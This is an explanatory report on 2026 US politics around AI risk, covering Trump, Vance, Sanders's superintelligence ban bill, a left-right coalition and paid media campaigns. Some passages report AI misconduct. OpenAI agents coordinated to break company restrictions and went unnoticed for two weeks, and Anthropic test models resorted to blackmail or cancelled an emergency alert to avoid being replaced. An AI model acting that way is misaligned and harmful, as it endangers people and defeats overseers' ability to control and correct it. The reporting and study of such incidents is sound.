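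The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. On speakerphone, Trump told the investors and founders in the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported him. WorldNetDaily, a right-wing news site, wrote in a headline that Trump "shatters apocalyptic A.I. fears".

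Basu attributes Trump's enthusiasm for AI to a story that suits his instincts: a race America is winning, enormous construction projects, a rising stock market and experts who tell him no. In Basu's view, Trump regards AI's success as his own and takes warnings about it as a personal attack.

Two weeks after denying the danger, Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September. He said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, with internal and external reviews of the technology, as reported in Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

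On 4 October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, lists Vance and Sacks among the members, and says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibility. The task force's first purpose, in Trump's words, is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World". According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. This partly answers Allen's complaint about not being consulted, though consultation doesn't oblige the task force to act.

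Trump's next significant remarks on AI came in a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on 8 November. Republicans had just lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats in the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). Trump called the dangers of AI manageable and said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. He was also willing to work on them with Democrats. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presented this as a new openness, but he had said much the same about guardrails on 13 September. His offer to Democrats may owe something to the election results, since he could now get little through Congress without them.

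On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" in its headline. Only the first version would mean he could still accept strict American rules. "Globalist" is somewhat more likely, because China's president, Xi Jinping, was calling for international cooperation on AI safety at the time.

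### Vance's position

Vance has ties to both camps. He worked in venture capital before entering politics and has spoken at the National Conservatism conference. The table shows his remarks beside Trump's.

| When in 2026 | Trump | Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | – | Sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI |
| Mid-September | Calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax | Calls AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", and warns of a "Frankenstein" |
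| 29 September | Announces the voluntary accord | Rejects "doomerism" but warns of cyberattacks |
| October | Creates the task force | Joins it |
| November | Accepts guardrails but opposes "globalist" or "robust" regulation | – |
| Early December | – | Warns that AI could turn Americans into wage slaves |

Vance's first remark, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, sounds like something Allen would say. Two weeks later, Vance told Americans that they "should not be scared", according to Sunil (2026) in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. After the White House meeting on 29 September, he said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Prokerala's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* reports that he considered this fear misplaced but thought the most advanced models already posed serious cybersecurity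 risks. In his latest warning, a speech at Samford University in Alabama, he said that progress in AI could in effect make Americans wage slaves in their own country, according to Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026).

Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls this a "half-skeptical act" that prepares Vance for the next presidential election. An ambitious politician has reasons to please both the donors in Silicon Valley and the voters who dislike them, but Vance's remarks are also fairly consistent. He worries about AI's effects on religion, work and crime, which would be problems even if people kept full control of AI, and he dismisses the fear that they will lose control. Similar worries led Hawley to propose compulsory testing, but Vance has so far not drawn that conclusion.

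### What policy changed

Between September and early December 2026, the administration added a voluntary accord and a task force. Trump also stopped treating every concern about AI as a hoax, which makes it easier for Republican officials to discuss the risks without contradicting him. The accord could be useful if outside reviewers see enough and can publish what they find, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty.

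The administration did not adopt the compulsory approval that Bannon and Kremer had requested in May, and its foreign policy hardly changed. On 1 September a White House official said that the United States would press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Trump took the same position in a speech in Shenzhen eleven weeks later. Amodei and Altman had both asked for more international coordination. So had the conservatives who signed the October 2025 statement, since a prohibition on superintelligence would not work for long in one country alone.

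The task force's report is due at the beginning of February 2027. Trump had told the group to report to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but after the midterm elections he announced that Stephen Miller would replace her.

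## The left and the cross-party statements

While Trump refused to regulate AI companies, Steve Bannon found an ally on the left in Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who calls himself a democratic socialist. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, and twelve days later he and Bannon spoke one after the other at an event in Washington. Both want the government to restrain the few rich men who control AI development. They disagree about how to deal with China, whether to rely on Congress or Trump, and what should happen to the companies.

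### Sanders's warnings

Much of what Sanders says about AI concerns jobs and inequality. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes him asking, alongside several union leaders, how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. In February 2026 he visited Stanford University with Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House. *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that Sanders repeated his call there for a moratorium on data centre expansion, while Khanna warned of a "new gilded age" under technology billionaires.

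Sanders brought up extinction in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a Wall Street Journal essay. According to the line under its headline, AI kills "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". This line warns of extinction in the same sense as Glenn Beck did in 2024, though it puts extinction last and qualifies it with "maybe". Newspaper editors usually write such lines, but this one also appears on Sanders's Senate website.

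More often, Sanders warns about loss of control without specifying the outcome. On 29 April he held a 75-minute panel at the Capitol on existential risk with American and Chinese researchers. He said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for letting foreigners tell the United States how to regulate AI, Responsible Statecraft reported. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in the newsletter Pekingnology, called his idea of cooperation with China a dangerous fantasy.

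On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He told them they were losing control of their technology, and that AI had just created new viruses for the first time, which could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions. He asked them to halt development of advanced systems and warned that Congress could step in if they didn't, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026).

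His case for the bill, in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with the companies' own statements. Their leaders admit that they don't fully understand their systems, and all three companies had promised to stop or pause if their safeguards could not keep up. Then in July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders concludes that the promised halt is now due and that Congress should enforce it.

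The companies could answer that one failure, which they have since discovered, doesn't show that they can't operate safely. But a promise to stop when control fails does little good if the company doesn't notice the failure for two weeks.

### What the bill would do

Sanders wrote the bill with Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. The October 2025 statement that Bannon and Beck signed called for a weaker ban that would end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

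The ban also covers more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Campaigners usually use the word for AI far beyond human ability. The ban might even apply to models already on sale, depending on how a court read "a broad range". A second definition, closer to the loss-of-control argument, covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

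The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency with scientific advisers. It would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. This would go further than the letter Bannon signed in May 2026, which asked the government to stop dangerous models only at release. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty". Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

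### The briefing for senators

Sanders also invited senators of both parties to a closed one-hour briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

Tegmark thought after the briefing that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, but he was one of its three speakers and so is a poor judge of its effect. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reports that he wants an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews companies' trial results before they can sell a new medicine. This is milder than a permanent ban, since a drug regulator approves medicines that pass its review.

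### Supporters and doubters on the left

Others on the left have taken up the warning without necessarily backing Sanders's remedy. On the morning of the briefing, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a testing system were in place. A week earlier, the site's *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring the danger.

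Part of the left thinks the warning is false or harmful. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) placed Sanders among the "doomers" and noted the opposing view that their warnings are another form of industry hype and that society should focus on AI's human-scale effects. Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender have made versions of this case, and Truthdig, a left-wing site, argued that eugenics lies behind the warnings.

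The doubters and Sanders distrust the same companies, but when an executive calls his own product dangerous, Sanders quotes the statement as an admission and the doubters regard it as advertising. The July incident is harder to explain as advertising, because a company gains little by revealing that it overlooked what its own software was doing. A bill that threatens the seller with prison would also be a very bad result for a sales campaign.

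Critics who call the warning harmful assume that politicians who take it up neglect other problems. Sanders has not done so, since he has campaigned on layoffs and data centres in the same year, but one senator's record doesn't show what other politicians will do.

Nobody seems to have measured how the left divides between these positions. YouGov's finding that liberals had become much more worried about extinction by September 2026 suggests that Sanders's side is growing, though it doesn't show that they would support his ban.

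### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute had been assembling a coalition of left and right for months before Sanders and Bannon shared a stage. On 4 March 2026 it announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the participants had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) describes the declaration's 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and the accountability of companies. The principles would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and make executives criminally liable for certain serious harms.

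One principle repeats the October 2025 demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Others require an off-switch and rule out systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The preamble, reproduced on the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI*, lists dangers to the economy, national security, privacy, democracy, childhood and faith. It does not list extinction, although it warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. As in October, people could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

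The endorsers included Bannon, Beck, Joe Allen and Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who has run for president from the left. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the progressive group Public Citizen joined the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The published list includes Progressive Democrats of America but not Sanders.

Campaigners gave different audiences different reasons to support the same text. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The progressive group Ekō told potential signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman were using the world as a laboratory to make the rich richer. Tegmark's explanation could appeal to both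 audiences. He said in a report carried by the newspaper Dawn that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". A trade unionist could therefore support the prohibition without worrying about extinction.

The institute published a poll with the declaration. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters, conducted on 19–20 February with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Given two visions of AI, 80% preferred one in which humans stay in charge, and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 89% preferred the first vision, as did 73% of Trump voters.

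That question exaggerates the consensus. The full questionnaire, *AI Principles* (2026), shows that the first vision also promised privacy, protection for children and accountable companies. A voter who cared about only one of these had a reason to pick that vision, whatever they thought about the speed of AI development.

On the more specific question of prohibiting superintelligence, 45% strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed, while about 9% disagreed. The total of 69% is close to the 64% in the institute's October 2025 poll. But 24% were not sure, compared with 14% for the principle that people must be able to shut AI systems down, so many voters may not have had a settled opinion on superintelligence. The question also offered no competing policy, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters present to them.

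### The event of 15 September

The institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington the day after Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) lists religious leaders, child-safety campaigners and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the participants. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, was also due to take part, according to Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026).

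Superintelligence was one of many subjects discussed. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before the children died by suicide, and that Judd discussed AI's bias against women. The organisers therefore gave a good deal of time to harms that some critics say are pushed aside by talk of extinction.

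Sanders said that if AI surpassed human intelligence it would "escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". He called regulation "as American as apple pie" and Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". He welcomed the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake and not just ease off the gas.

Bannon spoke next. He praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk" and acknowledged that they had quite different opinions of the president. He accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risks, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits. In the remarks reporters quoted, both men warned of disaster but did not mention extinction.

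### How far the alliance holds

In their alliance on AI, the left and right agree on a conclusion but not on the reasons for it. Toscano and Ekō, for example, both support a prohibition on superintelligence, but Toscano wants to defend the family against transhumanism, while Ekō wants to stop billionaires from enriching themselves.

Sanders and Bannon fit the definition less well because they share one reason, their objection to a few billionaires making decisions for everyone. But Bannon's belief that AI trespasses on the work of the Holy Spirit has no counterpart in Sanders's bill. Their shared conclusion, that the government should restrain AI companies, is also very general, and they agree less on four more specific questions.

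| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| A ban or a pause? | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI | Prohibition until scientists and the public are satisfied, and government approval before release |
| Who should act? | Congress | Trump, by executive action |
| What about data centres? | Moratorium on new ones | Criticises them, particularly their use of water |
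| Who should own AI? | Has discussed public ownership with Altman | Wants the government to break up the companies |

The difference between a permanent and a conditional ban may not matter for years, since both would forbid superintelligence today. Sanders and Bannon disagree more sharply about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, giving China no chips or American technology, before turning to regulation at home.

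Their positions overlap a little, because Sanders's bill also mentions export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad. Controls could slow China down or push it to negotiate. They could also convince Beijing that Washington wants an advantage rather than a pause, which would make a treaty harder to reach.

Bannon told the assembly that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while". His route, an executive order, would be quicker, but a president cannot create a cabinet department or new prison sentences alone, and the next president could cancel the order. It also depended on the president, who had mocked the danger the day before Bannon spoke. Sanders's legislation would depend on him too, unless Congress could override a veto.

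The two sides come closest on data centres. Axios named Sanders and Bannon as examples of a political realignment on the issue, and the conservative group Humans First was planning its own protests. Kashmir Reader reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop new construction until there are strong federal safeguards. In his essay, Sanders cites a poll in which 65% of Americans opposed new data centres in their community.

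But a neighbour who objects to noise or higher electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds the data centre elsewhere, which would not slow AI down. The House was preparing to vote that week on a bill to protect households from rising energy costs linked to data centres. If such a law worked, it could remove one of the alliance's most popular grievances without changing the AI race.

Ownership of AI is likely to divide the left and the right most. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reported that the two men met in June to discuss public ownership of AI. Bannon said in October 2025 that he wanted to break up the technology monopolies, which would leave AI privately owned. Public ownership would address the complaint that a few people take all the profit, but a government laboratory could lose control of a superintelligence just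 as a private one could.

Some conservatives who share Sanders's alarm would also resist his new agency. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an advocate of free markets and limited government was surprised to agree with Sanders and argued that the real divide was between citizens and "the systems built to control them". Conservatives who hold that view could see a large federal department as one of those systems.

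### The bills in Congress

In Congress, the alliance produced little joint legislation on superintelligence. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published on 23 September, attributes the bill to two progressives, Sanders and Casar. Bannon risks little by praising Sanders on a stage, but a Republican who sponsored the bill would defy Trump and accept a new federal department.

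Josh Hawley, the most obvious Republican partner, wanted something different. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he called OpenAI's conduct in the July incident "reckless" and demanded the details. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to get approval before deploying advanced systems. Left and right have therefore found it easier to agree on testing than on a permanent ban.

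*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers would "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose the race" with China.

Shepard and Birnbaum thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI bill before the end of the year, and by early December it had enacted neither a ban nor a pause. The Democrats' gains in November may help Sanders get a hearing in the next Congress, though Trump could still veto any bill it passed.

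## Podcasts, online video and paid creators

While Congress argued over these bills, campaigners on both sides paid to reach people through the videos and feeds they already followed. Nonprofits that warn about extinction sponsor YouTube videos and train creators. Groups that want light regulation buy election advertising and, according to one investigation, probably pay influencers on X. Some of the videos have millions of views, but view counts are weak evidence of what viewers came to think.

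### What a view count shows

A show can expose people to a claim, get them interested enough to bring it up at dinner or look for more, or change what they believe. A commuter may hear Joe Rogan talk about killer robots and forget it by lunchtime. Another may think about it for weeks and still decide that it's nonsense.

View counts measure only reach, and they measure it poorly. Someone who leaves a two-hour interview after a few minutes can count as much as someone who stays to the end. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to estimate how much attention donors get for the money they give to AI safety videos. One of the video makers they included replied that viewers watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average. He added that some podcasts buy advertising to raise their numbers. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes, for example,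 has far fewer likes than is normal for its size.

YouTube also has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or acted on it, as Percy objected in the same discussion. Finding that out takes surveys and experiments.

Most publicly available audience figures for extinction warnings come from *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a spring 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

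| Video or channel | Views | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Species video with "murder" in its title | 10 million | The creator's own figure |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million | Counts the trailer, not the film |
| SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million | The show already had a large audience |
| Another paid collaboration with ControlAI | 1.6 million | From 2025 |
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel | Just over 8,000 | Total for 2025 and early 2026 |

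Despite these video views, extinction had not become a leading worry. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told the newspaper that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. YouGov's April 2026 survey had a similar result. View counts can't show whether extinction would rank even lower without the videos.

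### How a long interview differs from a news report

A news report usually gives an AI researcher a few sentences and a critic a few more, which may only leave room to mention that a famous scientist is worried. An episode of Rogan's podcast often runs for two or three hours, long enough for a guest to explain the whole loss-of-control argument.

Guests on long podcast interviews are often challenged less than sources in news stories. A reporter is supposed to look for someone who disagrees. A podcast host may know little about the research and mainly wants the guest to be interesting, so a weak step in the argument can easily go unchallenged. A rebuttal, if there is one, may come weeks later in an episode that many listeners skip.

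Regular listeners also trust the host. Joe Hanson, who presents a science series for PBS, calls that trust "our currency" in Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*. Audiences watch closely for breaches of it. Some fans of Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, suspected that a chatbot had written four words in one of his videos. He had written them himself, but he apologised and admitted that he had relied heavily on ChatGPT for research.

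Joe Rogan has interviewed people on both sides of the AI debate at length. Roman Yampolskiy, who considers doom almost certain, appeared on his show in July 2025, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia followed that December. By late September 2026, Rogan was giving warnings of his own. In *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*, West (2026) quotes him saying "I think we're in trouble" and reports that he compared AI to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Rogan said people shrug when AI systems break into websites, and asked "what about when they take over the power grid?"

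Rogan warned about losing control of AI, but he did not say that everyone would die. His guest was the comedian Sam Morril, so nobody in the studio had the expertise to judge how hard it would be for an AI system to take over a power grid.

Joe Allen has discussed AI repeatedly on Steve Bannon's "War Room" over several years, which is a good way to keep the subject on viewers' minds. It is harder to say whether the programme changes their beliefs, because people who choose to watch Bannon probably already distrusted Silicon Valley.

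"The Last Invention", a documentary podcast that the journalists Andy Mills and Matthew Boll launched in 2025, is closer to a news report. It combines interviews with people who fear AI and people who want to build it faster into one story. Listeners hear the objections too, though the producers decide how much time each side gets.

The British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett usually interviews one guest at a time on "The Diary of a CEO". He interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in June 2025 and Yampolskiy a few months later. The show also covers business, health and relationships, so it can reach people who wouldn't look for a video about AI safety. But Hinton thinks doom is far less likely than Yampolskiy does, and someone who heard only one interview would get a poor idea of what experts think.

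*The AI Doc* is a 2026 documentary in which the director Daniel Roher interviews people who dread AI and people who welcome it. Its trailer prominently features Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. The trailer is a couple of minutes long and has 5.8 million views, but many of those viewers will never have seen the film.

"All-In", the technology investors' podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, offers the opposite message. The fund manager Gavin Baker told the hosts that the opposition to data centres was starting to look like "a CCP-funded campaign", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that this theory has spread among wealthy investors despite a lack of evidence.

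### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and the video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder" because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views.

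The detail comes from another Anthropic test, separate from the blackmail one, in which an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Many of the models tested canceled the emergency alert that would have brought help. But the executive was fictional, and the researchers had built the situation to find out whether a model would ever do such a thing.

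The conditions matter for the blackmail result too. Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026) explains that the model resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials after the researchers had removed every legitimate alternative. In a normal setting the rate was zero, and nobody had observed the behaviour in real use. The article criticises headlines and short videos for reporting the 96% figure without this context.

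The new title had a basis in the paper, but I would not call it accurate for people who saw only the title, who could easily believe that an AI system had tried to kill a real person. It also replaced the experiment's best-known result with a more extreme one.

Spartz's account is only one before-and-after comparison, and YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason. He has since moved from industry news towards stories about how superhuman AI could take over the world. He told an audience of creators in Berkeley that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

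### Who pays for the warnings

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors paid mainly for research, think tanks and training meant to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Efforts to reach a mass audience are more recent. Ladish concluded that the field had plenty of research on how AI can evade human control but needed people who could explain it.

The simplest arrangement is sponsorship, which ControlAI, a British nonprofit, uses often. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states that the group aims to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The group pays creators who already have an audience to make videos on the subject for their own channels. One video was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". A 2025 collaboration drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined.

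Green has publicly acknowledged that he accepted money from ControlAI for an episode of SciShow, but viewers may still not have known what he believed. In a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he said he takes a variety of views seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including ones with Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

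According to the fromjason.xyz blog post *Zebras all the way down*, Green read out the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement almost word for word in another warning, the video *We've Lost Control of AI*, but left out the word "extinction". The omission would fit his doubts, but it also gave viewers a vaguer idea of what Hinton and the others had signed.

The Future of Life Institute launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by the following spring. The accelerator's application form mentions a plan to spend $100,000 a month, which would come to $1.2 million a year.

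The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they publish must be about AI's effects on society. The rule covers automation at work as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet it entirely with videos about layoffs. Janet Oganah, one of about a dozen fellows in the spring of 2026, posts mostly about AI and jobs, for an audience that is about 70% women. The rule leaves the conclusion to the creator, though fellows also spend time among people who think AI might kill everyone. Mox announced a longer programme, in which twenty creators would work full time and in person for three months.

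Other offers leave creators less freedom. Huxiu describes a video that Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following, published on 5 September 2026. She said a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The firm had written the script, chosen the papers she should cite and specified how frightened she should look. She refused. The firm would not name its client, so the offer can't be traced to any of the organisations above.

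The same article describes an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute in key states, featuring a mother who talks about her child's suicide. A public relations company, People First, recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for the campaign. These people may well believe what they say, but viewers who take them for neighbours speaking up on their own would not know that a company had recruited them.

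Creators can label a sponsored video, but disclosure is harder with a fellowship because nobody has paid for any particular video. A viewer who finds one of a fellow's six AI videos a month later may have no reason to suspect that a programme requested the topic.

More such programmes appeared in the autumn. In October, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives to mobilise creators, the music industry and others. That month it also launched Team Human, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI.

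### What the industry side pays for

The other side has spent most heavily on elections. The best-known super PAC in AI, Leading the Future, launched with $100 million behind it, according to Fortune (2025). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

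The network funds one committee that supports Democrats, Think Big, and another that supports Republicans, American Mission. Citation Needed, which tracks the network, says this lets it back friendly candidates in both parties. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. The network's messages can be contradictory. A Think Big advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

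Gober's supporters at American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement before the March primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in it, only a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Such an advertisement helps elect someone who may later vote on AI rules. It isn't meant to change beliefs about extinction, and it can't do much to change them.

Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of the network, does talk about AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its plan for a multimillion-dollar campaign in favour of federal rather than state rules. The group does not have to name its donors. Huxiu reports that it has offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic piece about AI, which makes its methods look similar to those of the groups it opposes.

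The most detailed evidence on paid influencers concerns this side. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found at least two dozen AI campaigns that appear to come from Urban Legend, a marketing company with a large pool of right-wing influencers. The system seems to work like this:

1. A client wants traffic for an article, such as one that attacks "AI doomers" or defends chip sales to China.
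2. Urban Legend gives each influencer a link with a tracking code.
3. The influencer posts the link on X, usually with a comment in their own words.
4. The code records who clicks, and Urban Legend pays the influencer for the results.

More than 80 influencers probably took part over more than a year. Most of the posts showed no sign of payment, but one carried a disclosure naming Build American AI. Other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action, a group connected to Sacks. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

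The evidence is strong but circumstantial. The investigator identified the posts by the tracking address in their links, which leads to pages that list Urban Legend as the traffic source. Urban Legend declined to comment. The publisher, the Midas Project, is a critic of AI companies. "Industry" is a loose label, because one of the most common themes in the posts was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "woke".

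AI companies also advertise their own worries. In July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial about asking hard questions, which Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, read as a hint that the technology might be deadly. Critics who regard extinction warnings as marketing could cite the commercial as a strong example.

Funding for AI caution has been catching up with pro-AI funding. In July, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a campaign to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but it took in no new donations in the next three months. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) thought the pro-safety committees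 had become the major funding force. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and investors before the midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation.

### What a view costs

Abramovitch and Chen estimate attention by multiplying a video's views, its length and the share of it that people watch. Where creators gave no figure for that share, Abramovitch and Chen put it at about a third. They then divide the result by the cost, including the creator's time. The table combines their figures with the view count for Spartz's video.

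| Item | Cost per view | Minutes of viewing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement of about 15 seconds | 3 cents | 8 |
| Super Bowl advertisement of 30 seconds | 7 cents | 7.5 |
| Species' "murder" video | 2 cents | – |
| Robert Miles's AI safety channel | – | 32 |

The figure for Species is rough. Spartz put the cost of his whole channel at about $200,000 in September 2025, and all of it is counted toward one video in the table. Including later spending would raise the figure, and spreading the cost across his other videos would lower it. Miles, an early and influential AI safety YouTuber, had not confirmed the estimate of $1 million over ten years.

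The fees ControlAI pays are not public, but advertising prices give a benchmark. At 3 cents a view, the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views would have cost $54,000. If ControlAI paid less than that, it got a bargain, particularly since people probably watched for longer than 15 seconds. A creator who takes $5,000 from Build American AI would need about 167,000 views to match that rate. American Mission's $372,000 for Gober comes to roughly 50 cents per resident of an average congressional district, though many residents would have seen the advertisement several times and others never.

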